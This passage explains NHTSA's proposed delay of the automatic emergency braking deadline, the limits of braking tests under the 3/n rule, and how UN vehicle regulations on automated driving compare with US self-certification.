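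NHTSA's reasons for the delay show that current systems are still far from the standard. The agency cited preliminary tests in which the systems in 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency also says it is concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous for all road users, as quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026).

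FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal would also establish procedures to verify that a car detects a malfunction and alerts the driver. These procedures could make the warning requirement easier to enforce. Testers can easily block a sensor with tape or mud, but that test would not show whether the car detects glare.

The standard's braking tests cover only known scenarios with standard vehicles and dummies. By the 3/n rule, 30 runs of one scenario without a collision show only that the failure rate in that scenario is below about 10%. The tests can expose a poor system, but they can't show, and aren't meant to show, that a good one is safe enough to drive without supervision.

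UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers only automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Under the UN system, an authority must approve the type of vehicle before sale. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the car can detect other vehicles, and testers check the figure. The car must also recognise conditions that shorten this distance and compensate, for instance by slowing down or returning control to the driver. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA had to ask Tesla for comparable information about FSD after a series of crashes.

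The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation covering all kinds of automated driving systems. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, undergo an audit of how they manage safety, and report dangerous events once the cars are on the road. Such reports are one of the few ways to learn about unfamiliar objects that no test included.
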